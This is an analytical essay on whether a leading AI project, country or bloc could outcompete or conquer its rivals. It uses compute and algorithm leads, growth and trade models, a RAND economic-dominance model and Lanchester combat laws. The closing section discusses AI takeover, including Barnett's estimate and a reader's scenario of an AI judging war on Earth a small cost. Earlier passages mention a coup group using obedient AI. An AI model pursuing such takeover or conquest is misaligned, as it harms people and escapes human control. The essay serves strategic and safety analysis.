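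Some improvements barely show up in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 predicted text better. A project could therefore fall behind because it lacked a training method, however many chips it had.

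### Whether AI is speeding up its own research

A lead would grow much faster if the leader's AI could do the research that improves its algorithms. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated this at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models, staff and training compute. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation.

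The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it cut confidential details that might speed up its competitors, so it evidently thinks it has secrets that would help them.

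If algorithms were improving at twice the old pace everywhere, two years of gains would fit into one and g would rise from 6 to 36. The leader with 40% of the chips would need a lead of only about six weeks, and a project with 10% would need just over seven months. But METR compared Anthropic with its own past. If every developer has sped up equally, nobody's lead in algorithms has grown, and a leader with the same stock of secrets as before is now ahead by less time.

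OpenAI's data also show an acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predict text from the company's own code. Their prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Measures of the models' overall capabilities didn't speed up nearly as much, according to Radar Digital.

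There are less dramatic explanations for both companies' results. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then solved the problem and got the benefits of two years of ordinary research at once. In a comment on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the writer nostalgebraist notes that the pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI.

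If that is right, OpenAI led by about a year in one of the most important methods of the decade. It dominated the frontier for a while before Anthropic overtook it. Even a year's lead in all algorithms, rather than in this one method, would have made OpenAI's 11% of the chips equivalent to only 66 units, against 89 for everyone else.

### Research needs chips too

A small project might hope to make up for its lack of chips with better research, but experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

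pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labour here includes work by both people and AI. Doubling it without adding compute raises the pace by only about 46%, because the extra researchers share the same chips for their experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's acceleration to AI itself. METR, by contrast, saw no bottlenecks that would clearly stop research from speeding up further, though its detailed analysis of bottlenecks is redacted.

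In the invented world, the smallest rival has 10 units of compute and the leader has 40. If both used the same fraction for research and had equal labour, the smallest rival would progress at about 54% of the leader's pace. To keep up, it would need 3.1 times the leader's research labour. A small company might once have managed this by hiring exceptional people. But if AI does most of the research, labour also depends on chips. With equally good algorithms, the smallest rival would then have a quarter of the leader's labour and a quarter of its compute for experiments, and would progress a quarter as fast.

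A project that starts level with its rivals and improves its algorithms twice as fast gains one month of lead every month. It would take 2.7 months to get far enough ahead if it had 40% of the chips, and 14.7 months if it had 10%. If its algorithms improved only 1.4 times as fast, these times would grow to about seven months and three years. Its secrets would have to stay safe throughout. A project with 40% of the chips could conceivably manage this, but one with 10% would have to find a way to do research faster than rivals with far more chips, and then keep them from learning how for a year or more.

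## How growth widens a lead when rivals trade and when they do not

A leader that can't buy or invent its way past its rivals might still outgrow them. In the essay for Forethought, Davidson mainly considers whether a country could do this, and measures size by economic output instead of compute. A country that grew until it produced nearly all of the world's output might gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson leaves aside whether other countries would use force to stop it.

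### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. This growth is roughly exponential, meaning an economy grows by about the same percentage each year however large it gets. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative size doesn't change. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and after a century of equal growth it would still be eight times as large. If all countries grew at the same rate, a leader with 40% of world output would keep its 40%, so it would continue to pass the largest-rival test and fail the combined test.

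Davidson thinks AGI could change this. Today a country can't quickly use extra output to get many more workers. If AI and robots did all the work, output could pay for more of them, they would produce more output, and so on. Growth would then speed up as the economy got larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

In the simplest version, the growth rate is proportional to size. An economy that starts with output Y₀ then has, after time t,

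Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t),

where k is a constant for how strongly size speeds up growth. According to the equation, output becomes infinite at t = 1/(k·Y₀). No real economy can do that, so the equation only makes sense until growth runs into some physical limit. But larger economies approach the limit sooner.

Suppose the invented world's 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% are now shares of world output, and measure time in units of 1/k. If nobody trades, the leader's output at t = 2 is 0.4/(1 − 0.8) = 2, five times its starting level. The rivals' outputs are 0.75, 0.33 and 0.125, so the largest rival has grown to 2.5 times its starting output and the smallest to 1.25 times. The leader now has about 62% of the total. Its share passed 50% at about t = 1.4, so it met the combined test then. If the leader's economy initially grew at 3% a year, one unit of time would be about 13 years, and the leader would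 meet the combined test after about 19 years.

The largest rival stays 0.83 units, or about 11 years, behind the leader on the same curve, like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars on the ramp. The gap in size still widens as growth speeds up, because the leader grows more in each of those 11 years. In Davidson's example, a country 50% larger than its rival is 14 years ahead when both are growing at about 3% a year. If both economies eventually double every two years, that 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large. So one country can leave the rest far behind only if growth becomes very fast. Davidson finds it plausible that, at the limits of technology, economies could double in weeks.

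### What happened to isolated societies

Some historical evidence supports growth of this kind. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. He also assumes that for most of history technology limited how many people the land could feed. These assumptions imply that the population's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives an equation of the same form as Davidson's. The equation fits the data reasonably well until recently. Between 1750 and 1960 the world's population roughly quadrupled, and its growth rate rose about 4.5-fold, from 0.45% a year to 2%. After that the growth rate fell.

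Kremer also compares societies that had no contact. Rising seas cut Australia and the Americas off from the Old World about 12,000 years ago, as the last ice age ended. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes his comparison of them in 1500, just after Columbus. The Old World had the most land and the most advanced technology. The Americas came second, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australia was third, and Tasmania, the smallest, lacked even the boomerang.

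Four societies are a very small sample, and they differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size. But their order is what one would expect if larger isolated societies grow faster. Kremer points out that in the same model, larger countries needn't grow faster if technology can spread between countries, even after a very long delay. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but was much richer, because it could use technology invented elsewhere.

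### Trading blocs

Trade is the first objection Davidson considers. If several countries trade extensively, their combined economy determines how fast they grow. In the invented world, the three rivals could form a bloc with 60% of output and shut out the leader. At t = 1.5, the bloc's output would be 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6 and the leader's would be 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1. The leader's share of total output would have fallen from 40% to about 14%.

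The largest-rival test therefore applies when rivals are isolated, and the combined test applies when they trade with each other but not with the leader. The table, which assumes that each member of a bloc keeps its share of the bloc's output, also shows cases in between.

| Who trades | Largest economy or bloc at the start | Leader's share at t = 1 | Leader's share at t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
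| Nobody | Leader, 40% | 46% | 51% |
| The two largest rivals | Those two, 50% | 38% | 32% |
| All three rivals | Those three, 60% | 31% | 14% |
| Leader with the 20% rival, and the other two with each other | Leader's bloc, 60% | 46% | 57% |

In general, the largest trading bloc outgrows the others. If only the two largest rivals trade with each other, the leader has to meet Britain's old two-power standard, which called for a navy at least as strong as the next two combined. The leader can also recruit a trading partner of its own, but it then has to share the gains.

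Treating a bloc as a single economy exaggerates the effect of trade, since tariffs, distance and politics limit trade between its members. If each rival's growth instead depends on its own output plus some fraction of its partners' output, the leader's share starts to fall when that fraction is more than about 45%. The rivals would need to be closely integrated to reach that level, but much less closely than the regions of one country.

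If all four economies formed one bloc, they would all grow at the same rate and the leader would keep its 40% share. They would also grow much faster than if nobody traded, and by t = 0.9 the leader would be more than six times as rich. A leader that chose isolation would therefore give up a great deal of wealth, and it still could not stop its rivals from trading with each other.

The United States produces about 25% of world output, so on this argument it couldn't outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson doubts that it could bargain its way past half by making favourable deals with one country at a time. If the talks failed and the others traded without it, its share would shrink towards zero, so it would be negotiating from a weak position. The obvious deal would leave every country's share unchanged, and a century of trade has not given the United States a majority. A country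 that already has more than half can refuse any deal that would end its lead, because it would outgrow the others without one.

### How a country could get past half

Davidson finds it quite plausible that a lead in AI would take the United States past half of world output. He compares this to Britain, whose share rose from 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. American output is now about a third of everyone else's combined. An eightfold rise in that ratio would make it 8 to 3, or a little over 70% of the total. If China led instead, the same rise would take its share from 20% to two thirds.

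This is a very rough estimate, since it applies a single historical ratio to a country that starts out 25 times as large relative to the world. Britain's rise also took 400 years and left it with less than a tenth of world output. In *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), the economist Robin Hanson draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same period. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a lot on outsiders. Hanson thinks first movers have gained less with each great acceleration of growth, from the first humans to farming to industry. People have become better at sharing information, so others can adopt a new idea before those who had it first displace them. It is also harder to displace people you depend on.

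The two accounts can be reconciled. Britain and the countries it traded with copied each other, and as a group they outgrew everyone else, much as the bloc rule predicts. A reader of Hanson's post objected that AI might differ from farming and industry because a company can keep its code on its own servers, making it very hard for others to reverse engineer. If so, the leader might not have to share its gains with its neighbours as Britain did.

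A bloc could also produce more than half of world output without any one country doing so. By Davidson's figures, the United States produces about 25%, the European Union 15%, Japan 4%, Britain 3%, Canada 2% and Australia 1.5%, which adds up to 50.5%. Without Australia, the bloc would fall below half.

The United States has about 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 but only a quarter of world output. It might already be large enough to outgrow the rest of the world if growth came to depend mainly on AI workers, but it would be far too small if growth depended mainly on factories, mines and people to run them.

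### Depending on foreign inputs

The equation treats output as a single quantity, but an economy needs thousands of different products, and no country makes them all. The United States, for example, can't make advanced chips without ASML's machines. If it suddenly stopped trading, it would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could make more.

Davidson doesn't find this objection convincing. If the United States has more than half of world output and a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third, the United States still has more than half. It could also break away gradually, so that its output never fell but only grew more slowly for a while. If the economy were doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon make up the loss. The threat of leaving alone might get it a deal that let it pull ahead without any loss.

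But the example assumes that both sides lose the same share of their output. If a leader with 60 units of output fell to a third of that, while rivals with 40 units fell only to half, each side would end up with 20 units and the leader would lose its majority. A country that specialised in AI and bought its machines and materials abroad might well lose a larger share than its suppliers did.

### When followers can copy

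Davidson finds the third objection, technological diffusion, much stronger. Countries behind the frontier can copy discoveries that the leading country had to make itself. Japan and later China grew much faster than the United States for decades this way. If everyone learned of every discovery at once, all the economies in the invented world would improve their technology at the same rate, and there would be no reason for the leader's share to rise above 40%.

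Blocking diffusion would be hard, even for a government. Davidson notes that OpenAI made systems like o1 much easier for others to reproduce just by announcing the model and publishing a graph of how its performance improved with more computation per answer. Foreigners can also take apart any chip, phone or robot they buy, and the leader's own companies would want to sell to them. When an American company sells a new machine to a German one, both profit, but Germany also learns something about how to build such machines, which neither company has a reason to treat as a loss. The American government would have to ban such sales or make other countries pay for what they learned, and America would be poorer for it in the short run.

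AI might make the problem worse. Suppose the United States has far better AI than anyone else. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are still in other countries, and AI is worth more when combined with them. So American AI would probably show workers in German factories how to build better robots, and those robots would build the next generation, also in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell their AI, the German factory owners might keep most of the profits. Even if a single American company had a monopoly, it would still build the robots in Germany.

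Davidson concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of output, accepted a temporary loss, acted as one and worked hard to stop diffusion. He thinks a shared ideology or a single government could keep a winning bloc from splitting later. He can imagine a small group doing this after a coup, with obedient AI running the government and much of the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. He is most uncertain about diffusion, including how fast it would be and how hard anyone would try to stop it.

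### A small country with a head start

In a discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo disagreed with Davidson about diffusion. He extended his 2019 argument about slow leaks and spying to the copying of products, which also happens at human speed. If one country's technology advances 100 times faster than normal and foreign engineers need a year to copy one of its products, the product will be a century of normal progress out of date by the time they finish. Spying would also get harder, because AI would hold the important secrets and there would be no employees to bribe.

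Davidson replied that if AI made it 100 times faster to design a product, it should speed up copying at least as much, because copiers start with more clues. He was assuming that other countries would also have powerful AI, while Kokotajlo was assuming that only the leader would have it, or that the others would be months behind in an intelligence explosion. Davidson conceded that a six-month lead could be huge during such an explosion. If it resembled the one in Kokotajlo's *AI 2027*, he estimated the gap at about six orders of magnitude of effective compute, roughly equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times as fast and are much smarter.

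The size of a leader's advantage depends heavily on whether such an explosion happens. At the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues measured, a six-month lead makes the leader's algorithms only 2.4 times as efficient as a follower's, and the follower could make up for that with two and a half times the leader's chips. In *AI 2027*, the same six-month lead is worth about 400,000 times more, and no follower could make up for it.

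Kokotajlo went further and argued that China, or maybe even Israel, could outgrow the rest of the world with a six-month head start, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. He first imagined Israel with 5% of the world's compute and the United States with more than ten times as much, but he thought the United States would catch up quickly with that many chips. He therefore assumed that the United States would need six months longer than Israel to build superintelligence. Israel could spend those months selling drugs, games and software, buying minerals with the proceeds and converting its factories to make robots. If technology were advancing 100 times faster than usual, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary military progress.

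A small country would need very fast industrial growth to do this. If it started with 1% of the world's physical capital and everyone else's stayed the same, it would need between six and seven doublings to overtake them, or about one every four weeks for six months. Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the rest if it got past half of the useful physical capital in that time. But he doubted that capital would double even every three months so soon after the software explosion. Once that explosion ended, Germany would have nearly equal AI, and Germany might catch up if industry kept growing for many more years. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, leaving followers much less time. But he also said that Israel would eventually have to turn its economic lead into control of territory or a lead in space to keep the others from catching up.

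Davidson also asked why a whole country would pull ahead. An American AI company would trade with ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and it would have no commercial reason to favour American partners. If several American projects competed, German companies could hire American AI to copy American products. A single project could refuse to help them, but it might then outgrow the world by itself and leave the rest of the country behind with everyone else. The government would have to restrict trade severely for the whole country to pull ahead.

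### Making a temporary lead permanent

Even a successful leader could lose its advantage later, because technology can't improve forever and the others can catch up once the leader reaches the limits. Davidson argues that the leader could prevent this by taking resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so an economy that used the rest might grow about a billionfold, if it didn't run out of raw materials first.

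Taking these resources wouldn't necessarily increase the leader's share. A country with 60% of world output might get 60% of the solar system, particularly if the others understood the stakes and resisted. It might get nearly all if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, or if it convinced the others that it would never threaten their independence. Davidson leaves open which outcome is more likely.

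But a proportional division would still make a temporary lead permanent. If the isolated leader in the invented world claimed its share at t = 2, it would get 62% of the new resources and keep them after its rivals caught up in technology. If it could wait until t = 2.4, it would get about 86%. If the three rivals had formed a bloc, however, the bloc would have 86% by t = 1.5. The leader therefore needs to pass the combined test only once, when the world divides up the resources.

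### RAND's model of economic dominance

In Davidson's equation, the outcome depends only on size. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, models several other forces that could widen or close a gap. Sytsma calls an early lead a decisive economic advantage when these forces make it keep growing by itself, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time. This isn't the same as being able to take over the world, and the report takes no position on whether economic dominance would lead to military or political dominance.

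The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them: x for the quality of their AI, z for how widely they use it, and h for hardware. Each is the logarithm of a ratio. Once the leader's initial advantages have faded, and as long as hardware isn't scarce, the first two gaps change according to

dx/dt = λₓ·x + β·z

dz/dt = ρ·x + λ_z·z.

If λₓ is negative, the follower copies the leader and the quality gap tends to close. If it is positive, better AI helps to build still better AI and the gap feeds itself. This is the model's version of an intelligence explosion. The constant β measures how much a bloc improves its AI by using it, ρ measures how much better AI increases use, and λ_z is always negative. When hardware is scarce, a bloc can't use more AI than its chips allow, and the hardware gap follows

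dh/dt = μ·y + λ_h·h,

where y is the gap in income and μ measures how much of a bloc's extra income goes into hardware.

A lead can grow even if λₓ is negative. When hardware is plentiful, this happens if β·ρ is greater than λₓ·λ_z, because the leader learns from using its AI faster than the follower catches up. When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, it happens if β·μ is greater than λₓ·(λ_h + μ). The leader then spends its income on chips, which it uses to run more AI, and learns enough from this to stay ahead. For example, β = 0.5, μ = 0.05, and λₓ and λ_h both at −0.15 would be enough, but the logarithm of the gap would grow by only about 3.5% a year in the long run.

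Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random parameter values. The leader started with an advantage lasting 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded to it either quickly or slowly. Some of the ranges are based on data, such as the one for λ_z, which comes from how quickly people adopted smartphones. Others are guesses, and β and ρ could each be anything from 0 to 1 because there is no evidence to narrow them down. The value of μ ranged from 0.003, roughly today's level of investment, to 0.1, which would mean wartime-scale mobilisation.

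In about 20% of runs, the gap closed. In 39% to 62%, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Of these 2,024 runs, 96% had a positive λₓ, 80 reached that gap by reinvesting in hardware, and two did so by learning from use alone. Sytsma's summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a hundredfold gap of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. In the remaining runs, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

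These percentages depend heavily on the chosen ranges. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five runs in eight had an intelligence explosion from the start, and with these ranges a positive λₓ always makes the gap grow. The results are more informative when the two groups are separated. About 78% of the runs with an explosion reached a hundredfold gap, and about 5% of those without one did. The model is therefore good evidence that an explosion would matter a great deal, but not about how likely one is.

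The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on an assumption about diffusion. Sytsma starts from AI software whose efficiency doubles every six months and supposes that automated research speeds up this progress fourfold. He assumes that half of this progress matters for AI quality in the model and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader despite copying. If none of it stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be zero and there would be no explosion term, so the model doesn't resolve Davidson's main uncertainty.

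Sytsma also tested two policies a follower could adopt once the leader was five times as rich. One, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and makes it harder to get more hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely the leader can sell and use its AI abroad. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

| Policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
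|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0 | 30.1 |
| Medium denial | 6.2 | 67.5 |
| Strong denial | 11.5 | 92.8 |
| Strong containment | 0.8 | 19.3 |

Strong denial usually works if there is no explosion, though this result comes from only about 80 runs. With an explosion, it mostly fails and delays the hundredfold gap by only 1.3 years on average. If the follower acts much earlier, strong denial works in about a quarter of the runs with an explosion. Sytsma concludes that acting early may matter more than acting forcefully, but without an explosion, force makes a very large difference even at a fivefold gap. The model also assumes that a follower with a fifth of the leader's income can still restrict the leader's supplies, which would require control of something the leader couldn't easily replace.

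The model doesn't show which test a leader has to pass, because it treats all the followers as one bloc and leaves out alliances, third countries and trade in goods. To apply it to the invented world, we would first have to decide whether the follower was the rival with 30% or a coalition with 60%. The equations also compare income per person, not total output. If the followers had 100 times as many people as the leader, a hundredfold gap in income per person would only make the two sides' total output equal.

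## Conquest: defeating rivals one at a time, together, or from within

A leader that can't outgrow its rivals could still try to defeat them by force. In the invented world, the leader's 40 units of compute face 60 if the three rivals fight together, but never more than 30 at a time if it can fight them separately. How much fighting them separately helps depends on how losses build up during a fight. The calculations below treat a unit of compute like a soldier or a ship, which is crude but gives a rough idea of how much the rivals gain by fighting together.

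### The square law

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester and the Russian M. Osipov developed equations for battles in which both sides aim their fire, as Slavík and Švígler (2026) recount in *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields*. Let L and R be the sizes of the two forces, and suppose that each unit destroys c enemy units a day. Then

dL/dt = −c·R and dR/dt = −c·L.

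If we multiply the first equation by L and the second by R, both right-hand sides become −c·L·R. So L·dL/dt = R·dR/dt, and L² − R² stays the same throughout the battle. When the losing side reaches zero, the number of units the winner has left is the square root of that difference. Under this rule, called Lanchester's square law, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force fires more shots and loses a smaller proportion of its units to each enemy shot.

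If the three rivals fight together, they destroy the leader and are left with √(60² − 40²), or about 45 units. If the leader fights them in turn, it has about 26 units left after beating the rival with 30, 17 after beating the rival with 20, and 14 after beating the rival with 10. It wins because 40 is more than √(30² + 20² + 10²), which is about 37.4. The order of the fights doesn't affect how many units it has left at the end.

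A leader that can fight its rivals one at a time therefore has to pass a test of its own:

L² > R₁² + R₂² + … + Rₙ².

If the rivals keep their proportions of 3 to 2 to 1, the leader needs just over 38% of the total, compared with 50% for the combined test. The gap is much wider when there are many small rivals. A leader with 10% could defeat ninety rivals with 1% each, since 10² is 100 and the squares of the rivals' shares add up to 90.

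However, the hypothetical leader loses if any two of its rivals join forces. If the rivals with 30 and 10 units did so, for example, they and the leader would destroy each other, leaving only the rival with 20. Rivals that all attack the leader at the same time inflict the same losses as an alliance would, even if they have no common plan.

Today's AI companies are too close in size for any of them to win this way. Under the square law, with the chips Epoch AI estimates each was using at the end of 2025, OpenAI would beat Google DeepMind but have so few chips left that it would then lose to Anthropic.

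A leader might attack all its rivals at once so that none had time to react, but it would then be unable to concentrate its forces. Slavík and Švígler study an army that has to divide its forces between separate battlefields and can't move them afterward. To destroy as many enemies as possible under the square law, it should send each battlefield either nothing or exactly enough to win, with at most one exception. The invented leader would send 30 units against the rival with 30 and 10 against the rival with 10, destroying both but leaving nothing to use against the rival with 20. To beat all three at once, it would need more than 60 units, even if they never helped each other.

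### Quality and quantity

In *Lanchester combat models*, MacKay (2005) extends the square law to forces of different quality. A side's fighting strength is the effectiveness of its units multiplied by the square of their number. In MacKay's example, one army has twice as many units as another, but each of the smaller army's units is three times as effective. The larger army wins because its fighting strength is greater, by a ratio of 4 to 3. If the smaller army can split the larger one in half and fight the halves one at a time, it wins with nearly 60% of its units left.

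This affects how much a lead in algorithms helps in a fight. If better algorithms let the leader run more than 1.5 times as many AI workers on each chip, its 40 units can run more workers than the coalition's 60. But if the algorithms only make each worker more effective, the workers have to be more than 2.25 times as effective. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the leader would need to be about 5.4 months ahead in the second case, compared with 2.7 in the first.

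MacKay also considers a very small force with far better weapons. Its units can always find a target, while the larger force can't use its extra numbers. Suppose a project has 10 units and its rivals have 90, but each of the project's units is 30 times as effective. Under the square law the project loses, because its fighting strength is 3,000 to its rivals' 8,100. In MacKay's version, it still has 5 units when its rivals are down to 17, and from there it wins even if the square law applies for the rest of the battle. A large enough lead in technology can make up for being a small fraction of the total, but it has to be much larger than the leads between today's developers.

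### When concentration doesn't help

Lanchester thought ancient battles followed a different rule, the linear law. Men with swords fight whoever is in front of them, so each side loses about the same number and the difference L − R stays constant. The linear law also describes two sides that fire blindly into an area, because a larger force gives the enemy more to hit.

Under the linear law, a leader with 40 units beats the rival with 30, has 10 left and then loses to the rival with 20. Its rivals end up with 20 units between them, the same as if they had fought together. To beat them all, the leader needs more than 60 units whatever order it fights them in, so it must outmatch all its rivals combined even if they refuse to cooperate.

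Real battles don't clearly follow either law. MacKay reports that the square law fits rather poorly with the records of Kursk and the Ardennes, two large Second World War battles. He describes a more general model in which strength depends on numbers raised to a power α, which is 2 for the square law and 1 for the linear law. The hypothetical leader can beat its rivals one at a time only if α is above about 1.73.

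MacKay cites an analysis of a range of battles that implies an α of only 0.7, which means that a side's losses depend more on its own numbers than on the enemy's. Fighting rivals separately would then be a mistake, because the leader would need about 94 units to beat the three in turn, compared with 60 to beat them together. Estimates of α vary so much between battles that MacKay considers this kind of model of little use for predicting any particular one. It is even less safe to assume that a war between AI projects would follow the square law.

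### Putting a probability on victory

In Lanchester's equations the stronger side always wins, but real conflicts involve luck. Economists often allow for this with a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's resources into a chance of winning. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, discusses the most common one:

chance that the leader wins = L^m / (L^m + R^m).

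The exponent m measures how reliably the larger side wins. If m is close to zero, the result is almost a coin toss. If m is 1, a side with twice its opponent's resources wins two times out of three, and if m is 5 it wins 97% of the time. As m grows without limit, the larger side becomes certain to win, as in Lanchester's equations. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, describe contests with a low exponent as "noisy", because luck matters more than effort. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) associates a high exponent with conventional war and a low one with guerrilla war.

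The table gives the invented leader's chance of ending up as the only winner, in percent.

| How the leader fights | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three rivals together | 40 | 31 | 12 |
| Three separate fights, with 40 units each time | 30 | 48 | 78 |
| Three separate fights, smallest rival first, taking each loser's compute | 40 | 69 | 97 |
| A free-for-all with one winner | 40 | 53 | 79 |

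When m is 1, the leader does better against the coalition than in three separate fights. It is the favourite in each separate fight, but it has to be lucky three times in a row instead of once. Separate fights are the better choice when m is above about 1.3. If m is very large, the leader is almost certain to beat each rival separately and almost certain to lose to all of them together, so it matters a great deal whether the largest-rival test or the combined test applies.

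The second row of the table ignores losses between fights, so it makes conquest look easier than it would be. The third row assumes that the winner loses nothing and gains everything the loser had. A leader that captured the compute of the rivals with 10 and 20 units would have 70 by the time it faced the last one, and would then pass the combined test. When m is 1, its chance of beating every rival is 40%, the same as its original share, whatever order it fights them in. When m is higher, it should begin with the weakest rival.

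A fight can also end in a stalemate, which Jia and colleagues model by adding a constant to the formula's denominator. If m is 1 and the constant is 10, the leader's chance of beating the coalition falls from 40% to 36%, but its chance of winning three separate fights falls from 30% to 19%. A stalemate is enough for a rival that only wants to survive, but a leader that wants to take over the world has to win every fight.

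### Which model fits AI projects

Compute would affect a war only through what AI did with it, such as designing weapons, flying drones, planning operations, or attacking and defending computer systems. Drones that hunt each other would fit Lanchester's model of aimed fire fairly well. Cyberwarfare might fit it much less well, since a single flaw could disable a thousand machines as easily as one, and the side with more chips might not be the first to find it.

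*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a survey of games about dividing forces between battlefields, recommends the formula with m = 1 for conflicts such as electronic warfare. A defender who invests more than the attacker is more likely to withstand jamming, but can still fail. If conflict between AI projects were like this, the leader would gain nothing by fighting its rivals one at a time. If it were more like a battle between fleets of drones, fighting them separately could help the leader a great deal. AI projects have never fought a war with each other, so there is no data from which to estimate m.

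Hirshleifer thinks that formulas based on the ratio of two forces suit something close to ideal conditions, with full information and nowhere to hide. Where there are refuges, poor information and tired victors, he suggests using the difference between the forces:

chance that the leader wins = 1 / (1 + e^(k(R − L))).

When k is 0.04, a value Hirshleifer uses in his examples, the leader has a 31% chance against the coalition and a 32% chance of winning three separate fights, so dividing its rivals hardly helps. Under the same formula, a rival that commits nothing against the leader's 40 units still keeps about 17% of the prize, if the result is read as a share. Hirshleifer explains that finding and collecting all the spoils takes some of the victor's resources even when nobody resists. AI projects could hide copies of a model in many places, since the copies fit on a few disks.

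### What conquest demands after victory

A company that beats a competitor in the market only needs to stay ahead, but a project trying to take over the world has to defeat everyone who could stop it, including any rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons after losing. It then has to prevent them from recovering. Germany lost the First World War and was strong enough to start the Second 21 years later. If AI made everything happen 10 to 100 times faster, a similar recovery would take between a few months and two years.

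The leader that fights its rivals one at a time under the square law ends up with 14 units of compute, which is all the compute left in the world. But the losers' engineers and any surviving factories could make more. To prevent that, the leader would have to control the chip plants, power stations and mines, as well as the people who run them. If it destroyed them instead, it would lose much of what made conquest worthwhile.

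Occupation also uses up forces that the leader needs for the next fight. Suppose the leader leaves a garrison of 3 units behind after each victory. After beating the rivals with 30 and 20 units, it has about 9 units left and loses to the rival with 10. It loses in every other order too. Under the square law, the leader's margin of victory is so narrow that even small garrisons reverse the outcome.

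AI might make occupation easier, since obedient robots and AI administrators could do the work of soldiers and officials without deserting or changing sides. But the leader would need large numbers of them before the war, or would have to build them where people were trying to stop it.

### Whether bargaining would be better

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a powerful AI would usually do better by trading than by conquering. It could become very rich by working within a system of law and compromise, whereas war wastes resources and the attacker might lose. Barnett adds that if an AI could easily defeat us, we would be little threat to it, so it would gain little by defeating us. He puts the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

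Suppose that the invented world has 100 units of wealth, divided in the same proportions as its compute, and that a war would destroy a fifth of it. If m is 2, the leader has a 48% chance of beating its rivals separately and taking the remaining 80 units, so it can expect to end up with about 39, less than the 40 it has without fighting. If m is 5, the leader can expect about 63 and its rivals about 17. The leader then has a reason to attack, but any peaceful agreement that gives it between 63 and 83 units would leave both sides better off than war.

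But such an agreement might not last. If the leader's 63 units included 63% of the world's compute, it would pass the combined test, and its rivals could not make it keep its promises. They might prefer to fight while they still had a chance. An agreement would be safer if it gave the leader wealth without changing the balance of compute, but wealth can buy chips. The two sides may also disagree about how strong they are. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models negotiations between two groups in this position and examines when an offer exists that would guarantee peace.

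One of Barnett's readers objected that an AI able to collect most of the Sun's energy might consider a war on Earth a tiny loss, even if rebuilding took 50 years. People could also threaten it indirectly by creating new AIs with different goals. The same reader asked who would have the weapons in Barnett's system of law, since people with weapons have often taken what they wanted.

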